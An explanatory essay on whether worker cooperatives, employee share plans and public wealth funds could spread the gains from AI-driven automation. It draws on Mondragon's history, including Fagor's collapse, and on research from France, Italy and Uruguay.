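# Cooperatives, employee share ownership and public wealth funds as ways to share the gains from automation

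## Why ownership matters when machines do more of the work

Cooperatives, employee share plans and public wealth funds are three ways to spread company ownership beyond founders and wealthy investors. A cooperative belongs to its workers or customers, an employee share plan gives staff a stake in their company, and a public wealth fund holds shares in many companies for a whole population. None of these is new, but heavy spending on artificial intelligence has revived interest in them, because if machines take over the work of people who live on wages, those people stand to lose and the machines' owners stand to gain. The Congressional Research Service briefed US legislators on the subject in August 2026 in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*.

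### One firm, before and after automation

The labour share is the part of a company's or a country's income that goes to workers. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the people who own the business or lend to it.

A hypothetical firm produces output worth 100 a year with 60 workers, each paid 1 a year. Its wage bill is 60, so, ignoring taxes and materials, its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. The firm then buys machines that let 20 workers produce the same output. The wage bill falls to 20 and the capital share doubles to 80%. The extra 40 a year goes to whoever owns the firm.

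| Owner | Where the extra 40 goes | What the 40 workers no longer needed receive |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shareholders | All of it to the shareholders | Nothing |
| A worker cooperative that shrinks to 20 members | 2 to each remaining member | Only the savings already in their accounts |
| A worker cooperative that keeps all 60 members on a third of the hours | About 0.67 to each member, on top of about 0.33 in wages | The same as everyone else, since nobody leaves |
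| Outside shareholders with 70%, a trust for current employees with 30% | 28 to the shareholders, 0.6 to each of the 20 employees | The cash value of any shares they had built up |
| Outside shareholders with 50%, a public fund for 1,000 residents with 50% | 20 to the shareholders, 0.02 to each resident | 0.02 each, like every other resident |

These numbers overstate what the owners gain. Part of the 40 goes to replacing worn-out machines and paying interest to lenders, and customers get part of it too if rival firms buy the same machines and cut their prices. But the pattern still holds after those corrections. A cooperative can use automation to shorten hours at the same income, provided its members vote for that rather than for a smaller membership. The public fund pays everybody, but each person gets very little, and it would need stakes across the whole economy to replace a lost wage.

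A falling labour share does not have to mean falling pay. If the machines had doubled output to 200 and the wage bill had risen to 70, the labour share would have dropped to 35% while the workers as a group earned more than before.

Capital intensity, the amount of capital a company uses per worker, also rises. Suppose the firm's plant was worth 120 before the new machines and 200 after. Capital per worker goes from 2 to 10, mostly because there are fewer workers. This makes it harder for employees to buy the firm outright, since each would have to raise ten years' pay instead of two. AI is an extreme case. Large American technology companies spent roughly $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to an estimate given by the Congressional Research Service. Projections for US investment in 2026 are close to $600 billion.

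### Freeman's argument

The Harvard economist Richard Freeman makes the case for wider ownership in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015). He uses "robot" for any machine, including software, that substitutes well for human work, and asks readers to imagine one that could do their job and bring in exactly the same income. A worker who owns the machine keeps that income, has more free time, and can come out ahead by taking other work, even if it is badly paid. If someone else owns it, the owner collects the income and the worker has to look for a worse job. Freeman concludes that ownership determines how a technology affects people's welfare, however fast it arrives and whichever skills it replaces.

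Economists have long offered the reassurance of comparative advantage, which implies that even if machines are better than people at everything, there will be work for people where the machines' lead is smallest. Freeman accepts this but worries that the remaining jobs may pay poorly.

The other comes from Herbert Simon, who showed in 1965 that technical progress raises the price of whichever input is harder to multiply. Firms can build more machines almost without limit, while the number of workers grows slowly, so wages should rise. Freeman grants that this fits the long historical record, in which real wages have trended up and the return on capital has stayed roughly flat. But Simon treated all workers as alike and left out who owns the machines. The better a machine substitutes for a particular worker, the more downward pressure it puts on that worker's pay. Freeman stops there, but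 a machine that substituted completely for a worker would make labour as easy to multiply as capital, removing Simon's reason for expecting higher wages.

Freeman cited national accounts showing that labour's share of income fell between 1990 and 2009 in 26 of 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, including the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain and France. These figures are now old, and they were never clear evidence about automation. Freeman himself says that the size of the fall depends on how statisticians measure it, and that nobody has an independent measure of whether technology shifts income towards labour or capital.

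Freeman favoured ownership over higher wages or taxes because he thought trade unions had become too weak to win workers a share of the gains, and that ageing populations and tight budgets would stop governments from redistributing much. I find this the least convincing part of his argument.

Workers can buy shares out of their wages, a company can borrow to buy shares on their behalf, or the state can require or subsidise the transfer. Freeman's own examples depend on the state, including American tax breaks for employee ownership since 1974 and the profit-sharing that France made compulsory in the 1960s. Wider ownership therefore needs political support much as redistribution does, but a transfer of shares might need it only once, while a tax-funded benefit needs it in every budget.

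Freeman preferred employee ownership to the other available routes, partly because of evidence that firms which practise it perform better on average. But a worker replaced by a machine soon stops being an employee. Jack Moriarty, an advocate of employee ownership, opens an essay for American Compass with a manager's remark that employee owners love robots, since "robots will work all night and they don't take any profit-sharing". When fewer people are on the payroll, each of them gets a larger share, but more people get nothing. Freeman (2018) argued in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work* that citizens in general would need stakes too, through pension funds, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds.

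### Who owns American shares

Most Americans own little of the companies that own the machines. In the first quarter of 2026, the poorer half of households held 1.1% of the corporate and mutual fund shares owned by households, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The next 40% held 11.6%, down from 17.2% in 1989 and a peak of 21.2% in 2002. The richest tenth held the rest, about 87%.

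Stock ownership is even more concentrated at the very top. In *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*, Duprey (2026) uses central bank figures for the second quarter, when the richest 1% of households held $32.9 trillion in stock and the entire bottom half held $374 billion. Because the bottom half contains fifty times as many households, the average household in the top 1% owns about 4,400 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. For total net worth, which includes houses, the ratio between the two groups' holdings is 14 to one, compared with 88 to one for stock.

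The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* count shares in both private and listed corporations, so the total includes founders' stakes in unlisted companies. It excludes stocks in retirement accounts. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top tenth of households hold 88% of the stocks outside those accounts. Many employees own some shares through a pension plan, so these figures understate their ownership. Direct ownership is much rarer. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports from the Federal Reserve's household survey that only 19.0% of families held individual stocks in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000.

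The value of American households' shareholdings, including those in funds and some retirement plans, rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). That is about four-fifths of what Americans earn in wages and salaries in a year. In the second quarter of 2022 the same measure fell by $7.78 trillion, so anyone who plans to replace a wage with income from shares needs some way to get through the bad years.

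Freeman's argument depends on the capital share rising, and the evidence that AI is raising it is thin so far. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread labour market disruption caused by AI. By Duprey's figures, Americans still earned nearly three times as much from wages and salaries as from assets in the second quarter, although asset income excludes the profits that companies keep. The case for spreading ownership to replace wages therefore rests on a forecast, even though share ownership is already concentrated.

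### Return rights and control rights

An ordinary share combines return rights, which are a claim on a company's profits and on the rise in its value, with control rights, which are the power to vote on directors and major decisions. A company's founders or a legislature can separate the two. Moriarty's essay treats ownership as the main influence on how a company behaves, which is true only where shares carry votes.

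In the earlier example, a public fund owns half of a firm's shares. If those shares carry no votes, the fund receives its 20 a year in cash only if the directors declare a dividend. The directors, whom other shareholders elect, may prefer to spend the money on more machines or executives' pay. They may also issue new shares, which dilutes the fund's stake. If the firm has 100 shares, 50 of them in the fund, and sells another 100 to outside investors to pay for a data centre, the fund's stake falls from 50% to 25%. Dilution does no harm if investors pay a fair price, since a quarter of the larger firm may be worth as much as half of the old one, but a fund without votes cannot refuse a bad deal.

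Giving a government voting rights creates a different risk, because it can use its votes for purposes other than earning a return. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 Senate bill would nonetheless attach voting rights and board seats to the shares it transfers.

### Three forms of ownership

In a worker cooperative, the workers own the company and each has one vote, regardless of how much capital they hold. A new member usually makes an entry payment, which the cooperative records in a member capital account along with the member's share of past profits. The people who do the work therefore both receive the returns and control the company. Mondragon, in Spain, is one of the firms Freeman cited as examples. Customers can also own a cooperative, and in much of the rural United States they own the electricity supplier.

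Employee share plans keep the ordinary company structure and give staff some or all of the shares. The main American version is the employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, a retirement trust that holds the employer's shares for employees, who usually do not pay for them. Typically the trust borrows to buy out an owner, and the company repays the loan from its earnings. The lawyer Louis Kelso invented the ESOP because he had a fear much like Freeman's and wanted workers to have a "second income" from capital. About three million people work in some 6,000 privately held ESOP companies, according to American Compass. Under a profit share, which is a weaker arrangement, employees receive a fixed part of profit, in cash or shares, without becoming owners of the whole company.

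A public wealth fund, also called a sovereign wealth fund, is a government-owned fund that holds shares and other assets for a population. The money can come from oil, ordinary taxes or a stock levy, a tax that companies pay in their own shares. A payout rule sets how much may leave the fund each year, either for the government's budget or as a citizen dividend, an equal cash payment to every resident or citizen. People don't need a job to benefit from the fund. OpenAI has proposed such a fund for the United States, as Gardels describes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

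Four questions help to judge whether any of these could share out the returns of a highly automated company:

- Who is included? A plan for current employees leaves out the people whom the machines have already replaced, along with everyone who never worked there.
- Where does the capital come from? Members' savings may buy a workshop. They will not buy a data centre, and each outside source of money wants something in return, usually profits, votes or both.
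- Who controls the company? People with return rights and no votes depend on directors whom others choose.
- Does the arrangement last? Members can sell a successful cooperative, a legislature can abolish a fund or drain it, and new share issues can shrink a stake year after year without anyone voting to end it.

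## Mondragon: a worker cooperative group

Mondragon is a federation of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country of northern Spain. Five former students of a local technical college started its first firm, which made stoves, in the mid-1950s under the guidance of a Catholic priest, José María Arizmendiarrieta. The group's companies now make car parts, machine tools and bicycles, and run a supermarket chain, a bank and a university. Each cooperative is a separate company with its own members and accounts. The cooperatives share some of their profits and losses through common funds, and any of them can leave the group.

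### Who decides

In each cooperative, the general assembly of members has the final say, and every member has one vote, whatever their job or seniority. The assembly approves the annual plan, decides how to divide the profit and elects a governing council. The council is equivalent to a board of directors and appoints the senior managers. At Fagor Electrodomésticos, an appliance maker that failed in 2013, the council had 12 members with four-year terms, according to Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020) in *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives*.

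Members in each department also elect representatives to a social council, which works more like a trade union. It takes complaints about pay, safety or schedules to the managers and explains the managers' decisions to everyone else.

### One member's account

A new member pays roughly €16,000 to join, often in instalments. Each year the cooperative adds her share of any profit to her capital account or subtracts her share of any loss, and she normally cannot withdraw the balance until she leaves or retires.

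Basque law requires a cooperative to spend a tenth of its profit on education and community projects, as Arando and Arenaza Bengoa (2018) explain in *Inter-cooperation Mechanisms in Mondragon*. The assembly divides the rest between members' accounts and the cooperative's reserves, which must receive a legal minimum. The hypothetical cooperative below divides the rest equally between the two, charges half of any loss to reserves and half to members, and pays 5% interest in cash on each account in profitable years. All amounts are in euros per member.

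| Year | Profit | Education and community | Reserves | Added to her account | Interest in cash | Her account at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | | | | | | 16,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 800 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 1,025 | 25,000 |
| 3 | −6,000 | 0 | −3,000 | −3,000 | 0 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 800 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,100 | 25,600 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 5,400 | 5,400 | 1,280 | 31,000 |

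If she leaves after year five, she gets back €31,000, perhaps spread over several years so that many members leaving at once doesn't drain the company of cash. She has also received €4,205 in interest. But another €15,000 of profit per member has gone into reserves, which no member can ever withdraw, and she can't sell her membership to a newcomer for what the business is now worth. Her membership therefore gives her a much stronger claim on each year's profit than on any rise in the company's value. Economists have based a theory of underinvestment on this gap.

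Suppose the cooperative has 100 members like her and buys machines that let 50 do the work. The 50 who leave take €31,000 each. The €1.5 million in reserves, half of it from profits they helped to earn, stays in the cooperative for the 50 who remain.

### Results, pay and non-members

The group had sales of €11.3 billion in 2025 and a net profit of €618.8 million, according to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*. Orain's *Mondragon Corporation sales increased to 11,322 million euros in 2025* (2026) reports that sales rose by 1%. The group added 1,346 jobs, bringing its average workforce to 71,415. Its bank, Laboral Kutxa, earned €305 million, about half the total profit. The industrial cooperatives earned €251.5 million, or about €9,300 per worker, on sales of €4.9 billion.

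The usually quoted pay ratio between the best-paid and worst-paid members of a Mondragon cooperative is about six to one, which is very narrow for a large company. The ratio varies because each cooperative sets its own pay scale, and the annual report does not give a figure. It covers only members, and a great many of the people who work for Mondragon are not members.

At Eroski, the supermarket chain, 8,336 of more than 28,200 workers were members in 2025, or about 30%. Of the group's 26,975 industrial workers, 9,708 worked at plants outside Spain. *What Do Mondragon Coopitalist Multinationals Look Like?* (Errasti, Bretos and Etxezarreta, 2016) describes how foreign subsidiaries employ only non-members. At least 36% of the industrial workforce therefore had no vote and no capital account. The foreign share was about 38% in 2013. There is no recent count of members for the whole group, but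 LagunAro, its social insurance body, had 30,135 active members in 2025, equal to 42% of the workforce. This is only a rough guide because LagunAro also insures people at some cooperatives outside the group.

A century ago, the British social reformers Beatrice and Sidney Webb predicted that worker cooperatives which survived as businesses would turn into associations of capitalists, making a profit from hired labour. This has partly happened at Mondragon, but it can be reversed. An iron foundry at Tafalla, in Navarre, became a cooperative after years as a subsidiary, and by 2020 it had 455 members in a workforce of about 700, according to the *Fagor Ederlan Tafalla Case Study* (2023). Converting foreign subsidiaries would be harder, because it would give workers in distant factories votes on whether to keep production in the Basque Country.

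### Where the money for machinery comes from

A cooperative that sold voting shares to investors would stop being a cooperative, so Mondragon's companies get their first capital from what their members leave in the business. In the example above, that comes to €46,000 per member after five years, counting both the account and the reserves. If lenders match that amount, the company can afford about €92,000 of plant and inventory per member, which is enough for many engineering firms.

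For decades the group's bank supplied much of the rest. The first cooperatives founded it in 1959 to collect local savings and lend them to new and growing cooperatives. It also monitored its borrowers, and in the crises of the 1970s and 1980s it replaced managers who were doing badly. The Bank of Spain later made the group's bank spread its risks, and regulators now forbid it to treat Mondragon companies better than other customers. The group lost an easy source of credit and a supervisor that knew its businesses well, but these restrictions also meant that Fagor's collapse did not bring down the bank.

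Laboral Kutxa now helps the group mainly by giving money to its common funds. As of 2016, it paid them 30% of its profit, which would be about €92 million a year at 2025 profits. Other cooperatives contributed 10% of their profit to the largest fund, which paid for projects too big or risky for one company and helped firms in trouble. In 2016, the group's congress proposed replacing the old funds with two new ones. In July 2026, it agreed to strengthen its investment fund, as Baigorri Perez (2026) reports in *Mondragonek inbertsioen funtsa indartuko du, eta beste hiru negozio sortu nahi ditu*. Each cooperative also puts at least 13% of its profit into a pool for its division, which shares out the gains and covers part of the losses.

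Outsiders can also invest, without getting a vote, by buying subordinated securities. These pay interest, but if the company fails, their holders get nothing until ordinary lenders have been repaid. Fagor Electrodomésticos sold €185 million of them to the public.

### The failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos

Fagor Electrodomésticos grew out of the original stove workshop and became Europe's fifth-largest maker of household appliances. (Several other cooperatives share the Fagor name and are still in business.) In 2005 Fagor Electrodomésticos bought 90% of the French manufacturer Brandt for €162 million, with the approval of 82% of the members who voted. It could not raise enough capital from its members and its own earnings, so it borrowed, and its debts reached 81% of its assets.

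Then the Spanish housing market collapsed. Fewer homes were built, so fewer new kitchens were needed, and Asian manufacturers were undercutting Fagor on price. Sales fell by a third between 2007 and 2012, and by the end of 2012 debts equalled 97% of assets. By November 2013 the company owed €850 million after five years of losses, according to The Economist's *Trouble in workers’ paradise* (2013).

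The group committed €300 million from its common funds to save it, made up of €174 million in loans, €82 million in capital and €44 million in guarantees. The neighbouring Fagor cooperatives added €31 million, and their members took pay cuts of around 10%. One executive estimated that each of those members gave up between €15,000 and €26,000 in all, about the size of an entry payment. In May 2013 the group's congress created a special fund to back another €70 million loan.

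That autumn Fagor asked Mondragon for another €170 million, according to *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy* by the National Center for Employee Ownership, an American research group. Mondragon refused because it did not think the money would save the company, according to The Local's *Manufacturing giant files for bankruptcy* (2013). Fagor entered insolvency proceedings in November.

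Arando and Arenaza Bengoa attribute the failure largely to the market. Basterretxea and colleagues, who interviewed 30 people involved, think the way members governed the company made things much worse. Their best example is the refrigerator plant, which employed some 600 or 700 people and lost €14.5 million in 2004 alone. Everybody knew it was in trouble, but managers never asked the assembly to close it because they were sure the members would vote no. A member of the social council admitted that the council had used the threat of a no vote to protect jobs, and called this "a huge part of our guilt".

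The assembly voted on pay. In 2006 it rejected a 25% cut in the Christmas bonus, and the chief executive lost his job. In November 2008 it accepted a cut by 1,262 votes to 1,149. Turnout was 89%, whereas only a quarter of members had voted at the ordinary meeting that May. But large investments often went through with little debate, and former council members said that most of them had not understood the business well enough to challenge the managers.

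Fagor's voting rules also affected where it made its products. Its voting members were mostly production workers and technicians in Basque factories, while many of the sales staff and all the workers in foreign subsidiaries could not vote. In 2012 Fagor made 32% of its output in regions with low labour costs, compared with 55% at Whirlpool and 62% at Electrolux.

Governance probably deserves a good part of the blame for Fagor's decline. Fagor's share of the Spanish market had already fallen from 24.7% to 18.4% between 2000 and 2007, when the market was booming, and after 2008 its sales dropped faster than the industry's. But half of the people interviewed were senior executives, who had an obvious motive to blame the assembly. Many companies with ordinary shareholders have also borrowed too much to buy a rival just before a recession.

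### What the members lost and what they kept

Fagor's members lost their jobs and the capital they had put into the company. Many had also lent it extra savings, when keeping that money elsewhere would have spread their risk. Nearly 1,000 workers lost those savings, according to elEconomista's *Ahorradores y trabajadores arruinados se manifestaran*, and Mondragon declined to repay them, saying that Fagor had made its own decisions. The savers sued, but the provincial court of Gipuzkoa cleared Mondragon, citing time limits, as Argia reports.

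Mondragon did much better at finding people work. Of the 1,895 members who lost their jobs when Fagor closed, 1,012 were working at other cooperatives by the end of 2016, some on temporary terms. Another 526 had taken early retirement or interim support leading to it, 212 had joined the company that bought part of the old factory, and 145 were still waiting for work. LagunAro could pay members 80% of their previous pay for up to two years while they looked for work, so the cost to the Spanish state was small.

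Permanent posts took much longer. Fagor, a group of cooperatives within Mondragon, had given permanent posts to 454 former members by the end of 2024, including 41 that year, according to Grupo Fagor's *Memoria de sostenibilidad 2024* (2025).

Non-members had no such claim on the group. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for working conditions, reported that Fagor employed 5,630 people worldwide, about 2,000 of them in Spain, and that its French and Polish subsidiaries also filed for bankruptcy.

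Besides their capital accounts, members whose jobs disappear can get the group's help moving to another cooperative. LagunAro spent €21.9 million on employment assistance in 2025 and had another €177.6 million set aside for it. Moving members works when one cooperative is shrinking and others are hiring. If machines cut jobs across all the cooperatives at once, there would be few places to move people to.

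### Orona and ULMA leave

In December 2022 the members of Orona, which makes lifts, and ULMA, a group of engineering cooperatives, voted by large majorities to leave Mondragon. They were among its most successful industrial businesses and accounted for more than a tenth of its jobs. Both said they wanted more control over their strategy. They had proposed replacing full membership with negotiated agreements that would keep some ties, but the rest of the group did not accept this. Both remained cooperatives, so their workers kept their votes and accounts.

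Leaving Mondragon has not obviously hurt ULMA. Its sales rose by 7.6% in 2025 to a record €1.24 billion, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *ULMA alcanza ingresos récord de 1.238,9 millones* (2026).

The cooperatives Irizar and Ampo had already left in 2008. Common funds work as insurance, and the cooperatives that pay in most are the least likely to need it soon. When they leave, the remaining cooperatives have less money to draw on and fewer places to send workers. In 2013, Orona was one of the main companies that Fagor's managers were counting on to take their workers. Because any cooperative can leave by a vote of its members, the group has no good way to prevent these exits except by making membership worthwhile for its strongest companies.

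### Investment in automation

Mondragon makes a lot of automation equipment itself. Fagor Arrasate builds presses, Fagor Automation makes machine controls and Mondragon Assembly designs automated assembly lines. Together they had sales of €382 million in 2025. Fagor Arrasate is spending more than €20 million to expand, and Mondragon Assembly has developed four production lines worth over €80 million for a German automotive supplier. Danobatgroup, a machine-tool maker with 1,492 workers, had sales of €366 million and has launched a range of precision robots.

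Worker control does not rule out steady investment in advanced machinery. The industrial cooperatives invested €220 million in 2025, not much less than their profit for the year, and €984 million over five years. The whole group employs more than 2,100 full-time researchers. But the firms that build this equipment are an easy case, because their machines mostly replace workers in other companies' factories, so their own members gain from automation without losing their jobs to it.

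Fagor's members were also willing to invest in machinery that kept their own jobs where they were. In the about ten years before the crisis, the company spent heavily on renewing its Basque plants, including some that were losing money.

Mondragon's industrial cooperatives invested €220 million in 2025, or about €8,200 per worker. Large American technology companies spent more than 1,500 times that total on AI infrastructure in the same year. Mondragon invests much less in new industries. Its venture arm put €10 million into 14 deals in 2025, in fields that included AI and robotics. *Mondragon sets out growth plans at its annual congress* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that the group launched three companies in 2025 and plans three more by the end of 2026.

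## What studies of worker cooperatives find about output, survival and investment

Mondragon is one group with an unusual history, so its record can't show whether worker cooperatives in general produce less, fail sooner or invest less than other firms. Economists have predicted since the 1950s that they would, but for decades nobody had enough data to check. Researchers have since used company accounts and social security records from France, Italy and Uruguay to compare cooperatives with conventional (investor-owned) firms.

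### Why members might turn a worker away

In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward asked what a firm would do if its workers ran it to maximise income per worker. Its hiring decisions can differ from those of an ordinary owner, who wants the largest total profit.

Suppose a cooperative with ten members takes in €700,000 a year after paying for materials, and owes €200,000 a year in rent and loan payments. That leaves €50,000 for each member. An eleventh worker would bring in another €40,000, and people with her skills earn €30,000 elsewhere. A conventional owner would hire her at that wage and keep the extra €10,000. But if the members admit her as an equal, each member's income falls to about €49,100, so they turn her away.

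The table shows how changes in prices or fixed costs affect income per member. It assumes that nine members could sell €648,000 of goods at the original prices.

| Income per member, in euros | Nine members | Ten members | Eleven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices, fixed costs of 200,000 | 49,800 | 50,000 | 49,100 |
| Prices 20% higher, fixed costs of 200,000 | 64,200 | 64,000 | 62,500 |
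| Original prices, fixed costs of 350,000 | 33,100 | 35,000 | 35,500 |

When prices rise by a fifth, the members do best with nine, so a boom gives them a reason to reduce their number. Higher fixed costs give them a reason to add an eleventh member, who would share the debt. In every row, a conventional owner paying €30,000 per worker would prefer eleven workers to nine or ten.

Cooperatives may not shrink in good times as predicted. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, point out that the prediction does not automatically follow when output depends on inputs besides labour. Members are also unlikely to vote for a smaller membership if any of them might lose their place. And they can avoid the hiring problem by taking on the eleventh worker as an employee at €30,000 and dividing the other €10,000 among themselves.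 The Webbs predicted this drift towards hired labour.

### A machine that pays back after retirement

In 1970, Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich described the horizon problem in investment. Economists first applied it to Yugoslav firms, whose workers shared the profits but owned no stake in the business.

For example, a cooperative might consider a machine that costs €10,000 per member, paid out of profits the members could otherwise take home. The machine would add €2,000 a year to each member's income for ten years, a return of about 15% a year, which most companies would accept. A member who retires in four years would give up €10,000 and get back €8,000, so she would vote against it. To match a savings account paying 5%, the machine would have to bring her €2,820 a year, compared with €1,295 for a colleague who will stay all ten years. If most members are close to retirement, the assembly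 would reject the machine despite its 15% return.

The problem would disappear if departing members could sell their places at a price that reflected the machine's future earnings. Mondragon's capital accounts partly solve it by returning some of the retained profit, but real markets in memberships are very rare. In Uruguay, workers own fewer than 10% of worker-managed firms through individual shares, according to a survey cited in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013). Such markets are rare partly because the buyer also becomes a colleague, and a departing member has little reason to care whether the buyer is good at the job. The economist Gregory Dow regards this as a basic difference between capital and labour, since shareholders can sell their votes without changing who does the work.

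### Borrowing and disagreement

A cooperative that can't raise enough from its members has to borrow most of the rest. Lenders may worry that the members will vote themselves higher pay, misuse the equipment or take on risky projects, and they can't take control by buying shares. So they want the members to put in a lot of their own money. Most workers have few savings, and those with more would be putting them into the firm that already pays their wages, as Fagor's members did.

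The legal scholar Henry Hansmann added in 1996 that workers are a hard group to govern by vote. Shareholders mostly agree that they want profit, but workers may disagree about effort, pay, job security and new investment, depending on their age, skill and place in the firm. If the majority votes for equal pay, the most skilled workers may leave. Fagor's inability to close its refrigerator plant fits this argument. Investors can also disagree, because some want their money sooner than others. By Hansmann's reasoning, a company that automated its routine work and kept only engineers might be easier to run as a cooperative, since its remaining workers would have more in common.

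### Output and capital in France

If these theories describe real cooperatives, they should have less capital than similar firms and produce less with it. Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago (2011), in *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms*, tested this on about 7,000 French firms a year, about 500 of them worker cooperatives. All the firms in their main comparisons had at least 20 employees. One dataset covered seven industries, including construction, transport and business services, from 1987 to 1990, and another covered four manufacturing industries from 1989 to 1996.

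For each industry, the researchers estimated how much value a firm adds with a given amount of fixed assets and a given number of workers, allowing for differences such as the share of managers. Cooperatives and conventional firms were about equally productive in most industries. Where there was a clear difference, cooperatives were more productive, by 18.3% in paper and wood and 7.4% in printing and publishing, according to the estimates that best separate cause from effect.

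They then asked what each firm would produce if it kept its own workers and equipment but organised production as the other type does. In four of the seven industries in the earlier data and two of the four in the later data, conventional firms would have produced more by organising production as cooperatives do. Cooperatives would almost never have produced more by switching.

In the raw figures, output per worker was higher at conventional firms than at cooperatives in most industries. Some of those conventional firms had more capital per worker, and they often employed more managers and supervisors. The adjusted figures are better for judging whether a cooperative uses its resources well, but the raw figures are more relevant to members' incomes, which depend on what the firm produces.

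The French results fairly directly contradict the prediction that the horizon problem makes cooperatives underinvest. In most of the industries, capital per worker did not differ significantly between cooperatives and conventional firms, and in all of them the cooperatives' fixed assets grew at least as fast. The theory also implies that cooperatives get stuck at an inefficiently small size, but Fakhfakh and colleagues found no consistent sign of this.

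French law probably explains much of this. It requires cooperatives to put part of each year's profit into reserves that members can never divide, even if the firm closes. In 2006 these reserves averaged about €28,300 per employee, while the average member's own stake was about €6,300. A member near retirement therefore can't vote to pay out all the profit, even if she would gain little from investing it. The law also requires cooperatives to share at least a quarter of profit among all employees, members or not, so members have less to gain by keeping newcomers out. Among employees who had been with their cooperative for at least two years, 85% were members.

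French cooperatives also find it very hard to convert into conventional companies, so the best ones don't drop out of the data when investors make an offer. But the sample is still selective, because the study left out pharmaceuticals, aeronautics and energy, which had no cooperatives, and industries where cooperatives made up less than 2% of the firms in the data. The finding that cooperatives have enough capital therefore applies only to industries where workers had managed to found a reasonable number of them.

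### Pay and jobs in Italy

Pencavel and colleagues used Italian records from 1982 to 1994, with about 2,000 observations of cooperatives and more than 150,000 of conventional firms. They matched many of these to individual workers and followed people who moved between the two kinds of employer. The same person earned about 14% less in a cooperative, even counting the dividends it paid to workers.

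Ward's model implies that members should earn at least as much as they would elsewhere. Members may have accepted lower pay in return for a say in the business or a safer job. Italian cooperatives at the time also didn't have to pay the minimum rates in national union agreements. The estimate is based on people who changed employer, who may not be typical.

Jobs were steadier in the cooperatives. When a firm's sales rose 10% above their usual trend, employment rose by about 3.8% in conventional firms and 2.7% in cooperatives, while pay rose by 0.3% to 0.5% in conventional firms and by 1% in cooperatives. The estimates treat a fall in sales as having the same effects in reverse, so in a bad year cooperatives cut members' pay more, and their jobs less, than conventional firms did.

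Pencavel and colleagues consider these results broadly consistent with a model in which members maximise income per worker. But the results fit Ward's more striking predictions badly. Cooperatives hired more people when business was good, and their fixed costs had almost no effect on how many people they employed. The first test is imperfect, because a firm that hires more people for some other reason will usually also sell more.

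Steadier employment in cooperatives is only weak evidence that they would protect members' jobs from automation. These studies covered temporary changes in sales, after which the firm would need its workers again. None covered a case where a machine permanently replaced half of them.

After adjusting for industry, Pencavel and colleagues found that a larger share of the Italian cooperatives than of conventional firms had very little capital per worker, and a larger share also had a great deal.

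### Survival in Uruguay

Burdín followed 29,125 Uruguayan firms that started between 1997 and 2009, using monthly social security records. Only 223 were worker-managed, which he defined as cooperatives that started with no more than one hired employee for every five members. By the end of the study, 40% of the worker-managed firms and 53% of the others had closed.

Most of the conventional firms had fewer than six workers, and very small firms close more often. Cooperatives also paid less payroll tax. After leaving out the very small firms and adjusting for tax, Burdín found that a worker-managed firm's risk of closing at any given time was still 29% lower than a conventional firm's.

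The gap in survival between Uruguay's worker cooperatives and conventional firms was slightly wider in the boom of 2004 to 2007 than in the severe recession of 1999 to 2002. If members were keeping failing businesses open because they had nowhere else to work, the gap should have been widest in the recession, so this is probably not the main explanation. Steadier employment accounted for about a third of the gap, perhaps because people who expect to stay learn more about the job and share what they know.

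Burdín had no figures for output, so his findings on survival don't show how well the cooperatives performed. He cites a 2009 survey in which Uruguayan cooperatives had less capital, lower output per worker and lower investment rates than conventional firms. These results are much less favourable than the French ones.

The survival advantage also depended on the industry. Worker-managed firms had a 46% lower risk of closing in services, but there was no significant difference in manufacturing and transport, so the 29% figure should not be applied to factories. Burdín notes that theories about access to capital would predict this pattern, because service firms need less equipment.

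### Italian worker buyouts

People who start or join a cooperative may be more committed than other workers, or may pick businesses that suit cooperative ownership. Comparing existing firms can't separate these effects from the effects of ownership. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) comes closer to separating them by studying distressed Italian firms whose employees bought the assets and kept the business running as a cooperative. The study matched 93 of these buyouts with 326 firms of similar size, pay and hiring rates that also went through a restructuring but stayed in conventional ownership.

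After one year, the two groups had almost identical survival rates. After five years, the buyouts' survival rate was 13 percentage points higher.

Basic wages fell by about 9% relative to the comparison firms, with the largest falls among the highest paid. Pay fell by 12.7% at the 90th percentile, 5.4% at the median and 3.5% at the 10th percentile, although the 10th-percentile estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The same pattern appeared among people who stayed throughout, so the departure of highly paid staff doesn't explain it. Many of the new cooperatives also had no managers.

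Members can receive a share of profit on top of their wages, but the records don't show how much they got. Benveniste assumed that the cooperatives paid out the legal maximum, which would make total pay 2.4% higher than at the comparison firms, a difference that could be due to chance. In separate data, only about 43% of buyout cooperatives paid members any share of profit in a given year. For the firms with published accounts, the effect on pay therefore probably lies between a 5% loss and a 2.4% gain.

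The results on productivity and investment are much less certain than those on pay, because only 34 of the buyouts had usable accounts. Output per worker was 14% higher than in the comparison firms, but the margin of error runs from about 6% lower to 39% higher. Assets per worker were about 21% lower, with a range from 47% lower to 18% higher. Benveniste fairly describes this as no clear evidence of underinvestment, but the figures are also consistent with quite severe underinvestment.

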